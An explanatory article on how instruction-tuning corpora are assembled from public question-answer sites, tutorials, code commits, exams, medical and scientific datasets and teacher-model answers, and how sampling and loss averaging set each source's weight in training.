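# Instruction-tuning corpora mixed from public question-answering, coding and academic datasets: how sources are combined and what models learn from them

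## What an instruction-tuning corpus is and how mixed ones came about

An instruction-tuning corpus is a collection of written requests, each paired with a response, that developers use to train a language model to do what a user asks rather than merely continue text. This training is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. Few developers now write such a corpus from scratch. Most combine material that others have published: threads from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles, code, exam questions, academic test sets, and many answers written by other language models.

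Instruction tuning starts from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web. A base model learns a lot about the world this way, but this training doesn't reward it for being useful to the user. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, the version OpenAI had trained further, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

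OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes two parts to that further training. Hired labellers first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and training the model on these is instruction tuning. The labellers then ranked the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning used the rankings to make it produce more of the kind they preferred. The Moon example shows the effect of both parts.

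The distinction between a base model and a tuned one has never been sharp, because pretraining text already includes questions with answers. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, pointed out that many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, which amount to training data for question answering, and that a model could learn the format of a question and its reply from any web forum. Developers now add instruction data to pretraining deliberately. The recipe in the ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026), for an open model with 7.4 billion parameters, adds it in a middle phase of pretraining, before fine-tuning begins.

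### The loss and the loss mask

For training, a program joins the instruction and the response into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each begins. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in a form equivalent to this:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to that token. The factor $m_j$ is the loss mask: 1 for a token in the response, 0 for a token in the instruction. What remains of the sum is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. Take a request to translate a short sentence, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

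| Piece of the sequence | Mask | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the instruction | 0 | ignored | 0 |
| Translate into French: The cat sleeps. | 0 | ignored | 0 |
| Marker that opens the response | 0 | ignored | 0 |
| Le | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chat | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| dort | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| End-of-text marker | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

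The loss is 1.99, and nearly half of it comes from "dort", the word to which the model gave the lowest probability. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make the five tokens with a mask of 1, the supervised tokens, more probable after this instruction. The instruction's tokens add nothing to the loss, but the model still conditions on them because they are part of $t_{<j}$ for every token of the response. The end-of-text marker counts as part of the response, so the model also learns when to stop. In a conversation with several turns, the mask is 0 for everything the user wrote and 1 for every assistant reply.

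The formula has no term for truth or quality. If the response in the corpus had been a wrong translation, training would have made it more likely in the same way. People building a corpus therefore have to choose its responses carefully, which largely means choosing where to get them.

An *example* is one instruction with its response. A *source* is a dataset or website that supplies a set of examples, and a *mixture* is the set of sources in a corpus together with their proportions. A source's *example share* is its fraction of all the examples, and its *token share* is its fraction of all the supervised tokens. These shares can differ widely. Wang, Ivison and colleagues list 100,000 examples from Flan V2, a collection of academic tasks, with an average response length of 31.2, and 52,002 examples from GPT4-Alpaca, a set with answers by GPT-4, with an average of 161.8. If those lengths are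 token counts, Flan V2 would make up about two-thirds of a corpus of just these two sources by example share, but a little over a quarter by token share. GPT-4 is a *teacher model* here, which means its outputs serve as training responses for another model.

### From rewritten academic tasks to mixtures of mixtures

The first instruction-tuning corpora came out of research on natural-language processing, which had hundreds of labelled datasets but no common format for them. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets, covering tasks like translation and sentiment classification, and wrote ten templates for each. A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills with the fields of a data record. Sanh and colleagues did the same thing at about the same time. One of their templates, for a dataset about whether one sentence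 follows from another, reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the stored label of 0, 1 or 2 becomes "yes", "maybe" or "no". Some templates reversed the task, so that a set of film reviews with sentiment labels also yielded requests to write a review.

Wei and colleagues tuned a Google model of 137 billion parameters on this material and tested it only on types of task left out of the tuning data. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Practice at many tasks did not fully explain the result, because performance on the unseen tasks was substantially worse when the researchers removed the instructions and trained on bare inputs and outputs. For models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, tuning hurt performance on unseen tasks. Developers no longer treat that as a barrier, and now tune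 models with less than a billion parameters.

The collections grew quickly. Sanh and colleagues built the Public Pool of Prompts (P3) from 2,073 templates that 36 volunteers contributed for 177 datasets. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. Its instructions resembled a briefing for a human annotator, with a definition averaging 57 words, compared with about 8 in FLAN, and examples of right and wrong answers. An 11-billion-parameter model tuned on this collection outscored the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on 119 unseen English tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers.

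Academic tasks alone were not enough. When OpenAI compared models on requests from its own customers, people preferred InstructGPT to both FLAN and T0, the model that Sanh and colleagues had tuned. Each model did well on the kind of request its training data resembled. Customers rarely want a sentence pair classified as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the short responses in Flan V2 give a model little practice at writing long ones.

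Unlike the academic sets, community websites had questions that people wanted answered and long replies by people who knew the subject, with votes or moderators to pick out the good ones. The best-known corpus of this kind is the one in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which has only 1,000 examples, 750 of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Other projects asked people to write new examples. Wang, Ivison and colleagues count 15,011 in Dolly and 34,795 in the first Open Assistant set, far fewer than the millions that templates can produce. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of their training examples by hand and called the work laborious.

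Having a teacher model write the examples removes most of that labour, and this approach spread in the same few months of 2023. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 samples from 175 human-written instructions and answers, and had it produce 52,000 new instructions with responses. The data cost less than $500. Tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on this data took three hours and cost less than another $100. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca blind with its teacher, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to the teacher's 89. Alpaca also picked up its teacher's style. Its replies, like text-davinci-003's, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's.

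Two weeks later, LMSYS released *Vicuna* (2023), a model tuned on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The data therefore combined requests from real users with responses from a teacher model. LMSYS reported that GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to Alpaca's on more than 90% of questions, but described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". Model judges also have biases. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences correlated with the number of different tokens in an answer.

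With so many datasets available, researchers began combining several into one corpus. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned models on twelve public datasets separately and found that none was best at everything, so they combined seven of them to train their own model, Tülu. They left out Super-NaturalInstructions because Flan V2 already contained most of its tasks. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, used the same method to build a corpus of 513 million examples in 114 languages, writing templates for 44 existing datasets and translating others.

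Mixing data from several sources is now the normal way to build a tuning corpus. The recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, takes prompts from released sets such as OpenThoughts 3, WildChat and an Nvidia collection of coding problems, and adds sets made in-house. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes two mixtures, of 67 and 79 sources, that combine open, licensed and synthetic data. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 3.16 million examples, drawn mainly from open datasets, for a model of only 0.3 billion parameters meant to run on a user's own device. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon used 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Several of the 17 are aggregates, and two of those draw on versions of the same collection of competition mathematics, so the same olympiad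 problem could enter the corpus through both.

### Format or capability

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from instruction tuning. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in the style of a forum quarrel, a textbook or a helpful expert, and on this view tuning mostly selects the expert. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. OpenAI had made a similar claim in 2022, describing its training as a way to unlock what GPT-3 could already do, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

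Zhou and colleagues tested this hypothesis by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on their 1,000 examples. They asked people to compare the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. The judges generally preferred LIMA's answers to those of a LLaMA of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but format and style strongly influence which answer people prefer, so this was a fairly favorable test for the hypothesis.

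Some older results support this. On seven tasks already phrased as sentences to complete, FLAN improved on its base model in only three, as one would expect if tuning mainly teaches a model to deal with instructions. Alpaca nearly tied with its teacher in the blind comparison, but Taori and colleagues noted that it made things up more often. Alpaca seems to have picked up the teacher's style better than the teacher's knowledge.

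Chang and colleagues disagree, calling supervised fine-tuning "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". They tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model, on nine million examples. Before any reinforcement learning, the result scored 90.8% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 84.2% for the GLM developers' own finished release from the same base. It also led by 24 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but trailed by nearly 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These differences are large for a stage that is supposed to teach only style. However, both models had been tuned, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the skill the base model already had. Elsewhere in the same report, Chang and colleagues write that fine-tuning "elicits much of the model's capability", which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues'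 view.

The two camps also describe corpora of very different sizes. LIMA's has about 750,000 tokens and Rufus-Air's has 44.5 billion, some 60,000 times as many. It seems quite possible that a thousand examples can teach little beyond a format, while nine million, many of them long worked solutions from stronger models, teach much more.

An experiment by Wang, Ivison and colleagues shows why the matter is hard to settle. LLaMA 13B solved 14.5% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems when its prompt contained eight worked solutions, which should have been enough to convey the format. After tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, it solved 40.0%. Tuning may have added a new capability or made a latent one reliable, and the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues worded it does not rule out the second reading. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*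 (2026) makes the broader complaint that the hypothesis lacks a precise definition. Supporters of the hypothesis make different claims, citing how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, or how far steering can get without training. Critics answer that performance on many tasks keeps rising until the model has had significant further training. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it. The question then becomes how short that program can be when it can use the pretrained weights.

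## Turning forum threads, tutorials, code and exam questions into training examples

Public material rarely comes as an instruction paired with a response. A forum thread has one question and several competing answers, a tutorial has a title but no question, and the answer to an exam question may be a single letter. Corpus builders must write rules that choose one part of each item as the instruction and another as the response. These rules determine much of what the model learns, and they also discard much of the source material.

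### Forum threads

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities. The most popular is Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. For LIMA's training set, Zhou and colleagues dropped five niche communities and split the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on other subjects, such as cooking and travel. They drew 200 threads from each group, using a sampling method that spread the selection more evenly across communities. Within each community, they chose high-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own, and took the top answer if its score was at least 10.

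Suppose someone asks the cooking community, "Why does bread dough rise more slowly in winter?" The description below the title adds that the kitchen is at 16°C and that the same recipe took an hour in July. The top answer has 57 votes and is 1,900 characters long. It explains how cold slows yeast down, lists four warm places to leave a bowl, links to a chart of rising times and includes a photo of a dense loaf. The answer passes LIMA's filters because it has between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, doesn't use "I" or "my", and doesn't refer to other answers. A program then deletes the link, the photo and the HTML tags but keeps the list, as it would keep any code. It would also keep a phrase like "as the photo shows", even though the photo is gone.

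LIMA randomly uses either a thread's title or its description as the prompt. Its Stack Exchange prompts average nearly 120 tokens, so many of them must be descriptions. The description in the bread thread doesn't ask a question, so using it alone would teach the model to explain yeast when a user has only mentioned the temperature of their kitchen. *LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023), a corpus of 27,739 examples with mostly long responses, avoids this problem by using the question and its details together. It includes 50 threads from each of 88 communities.

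If the writer had added "I put mine in the oven with the light on", the thread would have produced no example, because the filter would have rejected the whole answer and the procedure that Zhou and colleagues describe has no fallback to the second-best one. The phrase "as mentioned" has the same effect. The filter also rejects a correct reply of 300 characters as too short. The example leaves out comments, even when one of them corrects the answer. It also leaves out votes, so training treats an answer with 12 votes the same as one with 900.

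Many of these rules concern style more than truth. The ban on "I" makes sense because an assistant that claims to keep its dough in the oven is making something up, though a cook's own experience may be the best evidence in the thread. To see whether the filters helped, Zhou and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6, and the model tuned on filtered data scored half a point higher. Because the filters for votes, length and style were applied together, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The minimum length alone might explain the difference, since a model judge may favor longer answers.

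Zhou and colleagues found that Reddit's most upvoted replies are often jokes or trolling, because its users reward entertainment. Votes were therefore a poor way to select replies automatically, so the researchers chose examples by hand from only two communities. They took 150 training examples from r/WritingPrompts, where people post premises and others reply with stories that are meant to entertain. From r/AskReddit they took only 70 questions, for testing, because they did not trust the top answers.

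The researchers wrote 200 examples themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it because early tests suggested that a consistent format helped. For the last 50, they took one example from each of 50 text-generation tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions and slightly edited some to match their own.

### Tutorials and pages without a question

wikiHow has more than 240,000 how-to articles, which anyone can contribute and moderators check closely. Zhou and colleagues sampled 200, choosing a category first and then an article within it. The title became the prompt and the body became the response. They removed links, images and some sections, and changed the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". Converted like this, every prompt has much the same form, and Zhou and colleagues suspected that this sameness was why wikiHow data gave a weaker model than Stack Exchange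 data.

Köksal and colleagues used 18 templates to get more variety from the same site, 14 of which include the number of steps. A seven-step article on making conversation could yield "List 7 instructions to make conversation" or "What are some tips to make conversation?" The program inserts a bare verb phrase, so some combinations are ungrammatical, such as a question that begins "As a beginner in make conversation". This probably does little harm, since real users make mistakes too.

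The responses also vary. Half include the article's introduction, and the steps appear as short summaries, long descriptions or both. The program counts the steps in the article, so a request for seven steps is paired with a seven-step answer. This gives the model practice in following numerical limits, with no manual labeling.

Most web pages contain no question to extract, so Köksal and colleagues generated instructions to match existing text. They took 15,000 passages from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web text, and asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 what instruction each passage could be the answer to. They varied the wording of this request to get formal instructions, casual messages and search queries. Their method, which they call reverse instructions, pairs each synthetic instruction with a human-written response.

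The weakness is that nobody wrote the passage to answer a question. Köksal and colleagues list several failures, which they describe as rare. In one, the model matched an excerpt from a blog post about a video game with the question "Can you tell me if Scotland exists?" The excerpt does confirm that Scotland exists, but it also includes an expression of regret about a mangling of the name Ypres and ends with the post's tags. Another response is a press release that includes a contact's email address.

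### Code

Much of Stack Overflow doesn't fit the format of a coding example. Beau and Crabbé (2024), in *CodeInsight*, cite an earlier finding that only 36% of its Python questions ask how to do a specific task. They began with 7,300 items, most of them from a collection that other researchers had already searched for how-to questions, and kept only about 2,700. They required a realistic question, code that closely matched it and could be separated from the surrounding explanation, and a solution that they could run and test. They excluded code that opens or saves a file.

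Some good answers fail these tests. The most upvoted question about pandas, a Python library for handling tables, is how to loop over the rows of a table, and the consensus answer is not to. Advice like this helps programmers but doesn't supply the working code that the dataset needs.

Five data-science professionals then turned each remaining answer into a function, gave its arguments standard names, rewrote the question and added three tests. The 3,409 examples took an average of 12 minutes each and more than 540 hours in all. A program can now check every example, which is a big improvement on a raw thread. However, the rewritten questions average about 13 words, which is shorter than people's descriptions of a bug usually are. Questions in DS-1000, another Stack Overflow dataset that kept the context, average 140 words.

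Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, found a far cheaper source of examples in Git, which programmers use to record changes to code. Each recorded change, called a commit, comes with a short message. Programmers often write these messages in the imperative, so a message such as "Round up the number of pages" already reads like an instruction. The message and the old code form the instruction, and the new code is the response. In this invented example, the model would be given the message and `total // size`, and would learn to produce `(total + size - 1) // size`.

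Muennighoff and colleagues discarded any commit that touched more than one file. They then kept those whose message had several words, began with a capitalised imperative verb and did not refer to anything outside the commit. A message that only says "fix" or points to a numbered bug report does not describe the change. This filtering reduced 57.7 million commits to a little over 700,000, about one in eighty. Many of the remaining examples are not programs. YAML, a format for configuration files, supplies 114,320 of them, about twice as many as Python. Excluding changes that span several files also removed much of the harder work in a real project.

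The researchers tuned StarCoder, an open code model, on a sample of these commits together with conversations from Open Assistant. Its success at repairing Python functions with a planted bug rose from 8.7% to 30.4%, though current models do far better. The commits probably helped much more with repair than other instruction data did because about a fifth of the Python commits are bug fixes.

Commits alone would have taught a model little about explaining code, because their responses are files and rarely include explanations. When Muennighoff and colleagues asked StarCoder to explain a function, it produced more code and scored zero. A version they tuned on synthetic examples whose responses were all code also did poorly. Training on the prose answers in Open Assistant fixed this.

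### Exam questions and health pages

The simplest way to convert a multiple-choice exam question is to use the question and its options as the prompt and the correct letter as the response. This leaves only a few supervised tokens and gives the model no practice at explaining answers. In *From Beginner to Expert*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) got more text out of exam questions by rewriting them as plain statements of medical knowledge, which they used for further pretraining.

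Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, used Llama 3.1 70B as a teacher model to write out the missing reasoning. Their prompts gave it the question, the options and the correct answer, and told it to summarise the information, discuss each option and finish with the right one. They did this for 182,736 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exams, 10,178 from MedQA, which comes from medical board exams, and 6,600 from a machine-translated version of HeadQA, a set of Spanish specialist exams. If an answer to a HeadQA question ended on the wrong option, they regenerated it until it ended on the correct one.

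Giving the model the answer ensures that its conclusion matches the answer key, but not that its reasoning is sound. A capable model can make a plausible case for option C whether or not C is right, so if the key is mistaken, the model would write several confident paragraphs defending the wrong answer.

Labels can be less reliable than they appear. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) draws on the many biomedical papers that have a question as their title and answer it at the end of the abstract. It uses the title as the question, the abstract without its conclusion as the context, and the conclusion as a long answer. For 1,000 of these papers, two M.D. candidates added a short answer of "yes", "no" or "maybe". Only one of them could read the conclusion, and they discussed any disagreement. The final answers were 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe".

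Jin and colleagues also made 211,300 artificial items from papers whose titles are statements. A program moves or adds a verb, so a title about heart rhythms becomes "Do spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome?" The label is "yes" unless the original verb was negative. As a result, 92.8% of the labels are "yes", 7.2% are "no" and none are "maybe". Jin and colleagues called this data noisy and meant it for a first phase of training, before the better data.

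Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used this artificial part of PubMedQA for 210,257 of their roughly 420,000 expanded answers, so about half of the written-out reasoning supports a label derived from the grammar of a paper's title. Most of those labels are probably faithful to the paper, since authors tend to put their finding in the title. But very few of these examples have evidence that fails to support the claim, and none have unclear evidence, an imbalance that the added reasoning makes harder to notice.

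Health websites are easier to convert because their pages already have headings. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) describes *MedQuAD*, a collection of 47,457 question-answer pairs from 12 sites connected with the US National Institutes of Health. Patterns written for each site turn a section on treatment, for example, into the answer to "What are the treatments for [disease]?" Nearly two-thirds of the pairs come from two sources, a medical encyclopedia and a drug reference.

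The conversion leaves traces in the examples. An answer about a rare cancer begins with "Key Points" and a list of body parts from the page's outline, and later refers the reader to "separate sections of this summary" that are not in the example. The question patterns also produce questions that start "What is (are)", because the program can't determine whether a disease's name is singular or plural. The same "(are)" appears six years later in a sample from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' corpus, after a new opening sentence that asks for complete and scientifically grounded answers.

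Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024), in *Med42-v2*, mixed these medical sources with Stack Exchange threads and general instruction data to tune Llama 3 models for clinical use. These are some of the rows in their published list:

| Source | Original material | Examples | Stated share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Multiple-choice exams | 180,462 | 13.92% |
| Stack Exchange | Threads from six communities | 64,246 | 4.96% |
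| MedQuAD | Health web pages | 14,553 | 1.12% |
| MedQA | Multiple-choice exams | 11,290 | 0.87% |
| HeadQA | Multiple-choice exams | 2,657 | 0.20% |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 499 | 0.04% |
| SlimOrca, three parts | Academic tasks with GPT-written answers | 292,576 | 22.57% |

The shares may be inaccurate because they are based on a stated medical total of 952,942 examples, while the medical rows in the full list add up to 547,542. If the rows are right and the total is wrong, Stack Exchange makes up about 7% of the corpus, not 5%. Christophe and colleagues also use "medical" broadly. The 73.5% of the corpus they class as medical includes all the threads from the six Stack Exchange communities, one of which is about fitness and another about academic life.

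PubMedQA supplies 499 examples here and 210,257 in the Aloe corpus. The smaller number is consistent with using the half of the expert-labelled set that Jin and colleagues did not reserve for testing. A corpus that lists PubMedQA as a source may therefore contain a few hundred examples labelled by people with medical training, or a couple of hundred thousand with labels guessed from article titles.

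### Scientific datasets

Many datasets with careful human annotation already exist for tasks based on research papers. *SciRIFF* (Wadden, Shi and colleagues, 2024) converted 54 of them into 137,000 instructions. Each instruction gives the model part of a paper and asks for something it can derive from the text, such as a summary, a list of the chemicals and diseases mentioned, or a verdict on whether the evidence supports a claim. The collection excludes general reasoning tests that don't depend on a paper and tasks that require searching other documents.

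For each dataset, a researcher wrote one template and a second researcher checked it. The team had also tried using a language model to write the templates, but its instructions were often vague about the form of the answer. The form matters because 34 of the datasets call for structured output, for which the team used JSON, a format that other software can read. For example, the response in a claim-checking task contains the verdict and the sentences from the abstract that justify it. The annotators' reasoning is missing, as it was from the original datasets.

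These examples look very different from forum questions. The prompts average over 1,200 tokens, compared with about 350 in Flan, because they contain long stretches of the paper. Wadden and colleagues trained on a version with a limit of 4,096 tokens per example. They shortened longer items where they could and discarded the rest, so long papers are the most likely to be excluded.

Further tuning on a sample of SciRIFF, mixed with general data, raised the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2's average score on nine held-out tasks from 36.7 to 47.0. Some of this gain probably comes from learning the output format. Wadden and colleagues noticed that Llama 2's chat model often failed to produce a properly structured answer and scored zero on one of the extraction tasks.

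### Keeping the question and replacing the answer

Wadden and colleagues preferred human annotations because they could trust them to be correct, and saw no reason to use "potentially noisy synthetic data" before the human annotations ran out. Köksal and colleagues had similar worries a year earlier, and cited an estimate that only 54% of the examples in Self-Instruct, an early model-written set, were fully valid. Teacher models have improved a great deal since then, and many developers now keep the human question but have a teacher model write a new answer, even where a human answer exists.

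Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, used questions from seven public medical datasets, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b wrote about 338,000 additional questions and all the answers, for a final corpus of 533,888 examples. In the PubMedQA examples, the model's answer replaced the conclusion written by the study's researchers.

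The most visible effect is on style. Zhou and colleagues needed rules about pronouns, length and cross-references to give answers from hundreds of strangers a consistent style, while answers from a single teacher model are consistent without such rules. The model trained on them then picks up the teacher's habits, as Alpaca did. All six models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tuned wrote longer answers than before. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, rose from 39.4% to 49.3% on HealthBench, where a model grades open-ended answers against criteria written by doctors. After a correction for length, it rose from 35.7% to 40.3%, about half as much.

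Using a different model to write the answers affects the result even when the questions stay the same, so a list of question sources would not show the difference. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B write the answers instead, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 1.86 points lower on multiple-choice medical questions but 6.8 points higher on a test of following instructions.

When a teacher model rewrites the answers, every supervised token comes from the teacher. The exam writers and patients who supplied the questions still influence what the corpus is about, but the student model isn't trained to reproduce their words. With reverse instructions, a model writes the question and all the supervised text is human. Calling either corpus "partly synthetic" doesn't show who wrote the supervised text.

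It is harder to tell whether the new answers are correct. Where a question had a known answer, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues gave the teacher model up to eight attempts and dropped the question if it never reached that answer. With four options, a model guessing at random would pick the right letter at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. The check is more useful than that figure suggests because real models tend to repeat the same mistake, but a right letter can still follow bad reasoning. For most of the additional questions, the "known" answer also came from gpt-oss-120b, so the check only shows that the model's answers are consistent with each other. Open-ended questions had no answer to check against.

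A clinician rejected 10 of 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues then regenerated answers that had been cut off and began dropping questions whose answers never matched. Two model judges still flagged between 9.7% and 12.2% of a sample from the final corpus. It's unclear how reliable that figure is, because the judges caught only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations in the researchers' audit.

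Human answers also contain errors, and nobody ran a comparable audit on the Stack Exchange threads in LIMA. But using a teacher model can also limit the data to questions it can answer. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues dropped around 8% of the multiple-choice questions because gpt-oss-120b never gave the expected answer. The answer key may be wrong for some of these, but the rest were too hard for the teacher and are probably among the most useful in the set.

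## How much each source counts in training

At each step of training, a program draws a batch of examples and combines their losses into one number. A source has more influence if the program draws its examples more often or if each of its examples makes up more of the combined loss. A list of datasets usually leaves out the settings that determine how often examples are drawn and how much each one counts.

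One formula covers most of this. Suppose source $s$ has $N_s$ examples, training uses each of them $e_s$ times on average, and $n$ is the number of supervised tokens in an example. The source's share of the total weight is then

$$w_s = \frac{N_s \, e_s \, \overline{n_s^{\alpha}}}{\sum_u N_u \, e_u \, \overline{n_u^{\alpha}}}$$

where the bar means an average over the source's examples. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how the program averages the loss. It is 1 if every supervised token counts equally and 0 if every example does. Without repetition, $w_s$ is the source's token share in the first case and its example share in the second.

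### Caps, repetition and temperature

The simplest way to draw examples is to pool all the sources and pick at random, so that each source appears in proportion to its size. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this proportional sampling as a common default in large-scale training. Proportional sampling repeats all sources equally, which keeps the highest number of repetitions of any source as low as possible for a fixed amount of training. However, a very large source crowds out the small ones.

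One remedy is a cap. The program calculates the proportions as if no source had more than $K$ examples:

$$p_s = \frac{\min(N_s, K)}{\sum_u \min(N_u, K)}$$

*ExT5* (2021) describes a collection of 107 language tasks and 18 million examples. The training program drew from each dataset in proportion to its size, but counted no more than 300,000 examples for any of them, so a dataset of three million got no more draws than one of 300,000. The program could still draw any of the three million, but it drew each one less often. Upsampling gives a small source more weight by repeating its examples. If a developer lists a source three times and trains for three epochs (passes through the corpus), the model sees each of that source's examples nine times.

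Temperature sampling adjusts all the sources at once:

$$p_s = \frac{N_s^{1/T}}{\sum_u N_u^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is proportional sampling, and as $T$ grows the shares become closer to equal. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 3 to spread LIMA's Stack Exchange threads across communities. By this formula, a community with 1,000 times as many questions as another would get 10 times as many draws.

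*MedVision* (2025) applies the formula to fine-tuning on medical images. The training set has 110,000 examples of detection, 5,500 of estimating the size of tumours and lesions, and 5,500 of measuring angles and distances. One epoch has as many draws as the set has examples, and the program can draw the same example more than once. The formula gives these results at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Detection, share of draws | Each small task, share of draws | Average uses of a detection example | Average uses of a small-task example |
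|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 4.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 15.5% | 0.76 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 51.4% | 24.3% | 0.57 | 5.3 |
| No limit (equal shares) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.37 | 7.3 |

At a temperature of 2, random sampling would miss nearly half of the detection examples in an epoch, while the model would see each measurement example three or four times. Sampling tasks more evenly therefore repeats examples from small tasks more often, and with enough repetition a model starts to memorise them.

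*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, compared these options on a mixture of labelled tasks and a huge set of unlabelled text. Raising the cap from about 65,000 examples to 2.1 million improved English-to-French translation, which had a great deal of data, from 34.99 to 37.22. But it lowered the score on SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests, from 69.95 to 65.10. A temperature of 2 came close to the better result on both, with 36.72 and 69.92. Equal shares did worst on both, with 34.31 and 63.37, and the researchers suspected that the model had memorised the small datasets and seen too little of the large ones. The experiment shows how much the drawing rule can matter when the data stay the same. But a temperature of 2 is not a rule for tuning a modern model, because the model tested had only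 220 million parameters and did its pretraining and its labelled tasks together.

### Averaging by token or by example

The loss for the short French translation earlier was a sum over one response, but a batch contains many responses, so the program has to combine their losses. Token averaging adds up the losses of all the supervised tokens in the batch and divides by the number of those tokens. Example averaging first takes the average within each response and then averages those results.

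In a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, averaging the loss over all tokens gives the long answer 99% of the weight. Averaging within each answer first, then across answers, gives each answer half the weight, so a token in the short answer counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a November report on a model for text and images, puts both methods into one family:

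$$L = \sum_i \frac{n_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j n_j^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \ell_{i,t}$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of example $i$, and $n_i$ is the example's number of supervised tokens. When $\alpha = 1$, the $n_i$ in the numerator and denominator cancel, which leaves the total loss divided by the total number of supervised tokens. When $\alpha = 0$, the first fraction is one over the number of examples, so the result is the average of the examples' mean token losses. The report also uses $\alpha = 1/2$, which weights an example by the square root of its length, so an example with 16 times as many supervised tokens gets 4 times the weight. In the batch above, the long answer would get 91% of the weight.

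In pretraining, the Youtu team used token averaging for the stages with shorter sequences and switched to the square root for the last stage, which had sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. The team also trained a version with each rule on 100 billion tokens. The average score on text was 61.90 with both, while the average on images and text rose from 61.81 to 62.54 with the square root, almost entirely because the model got better at locating things in pictures. Scores on long inputs rose by about half a point. These gains are small and come from a single comparison, but they suggest that the square root does little harm.

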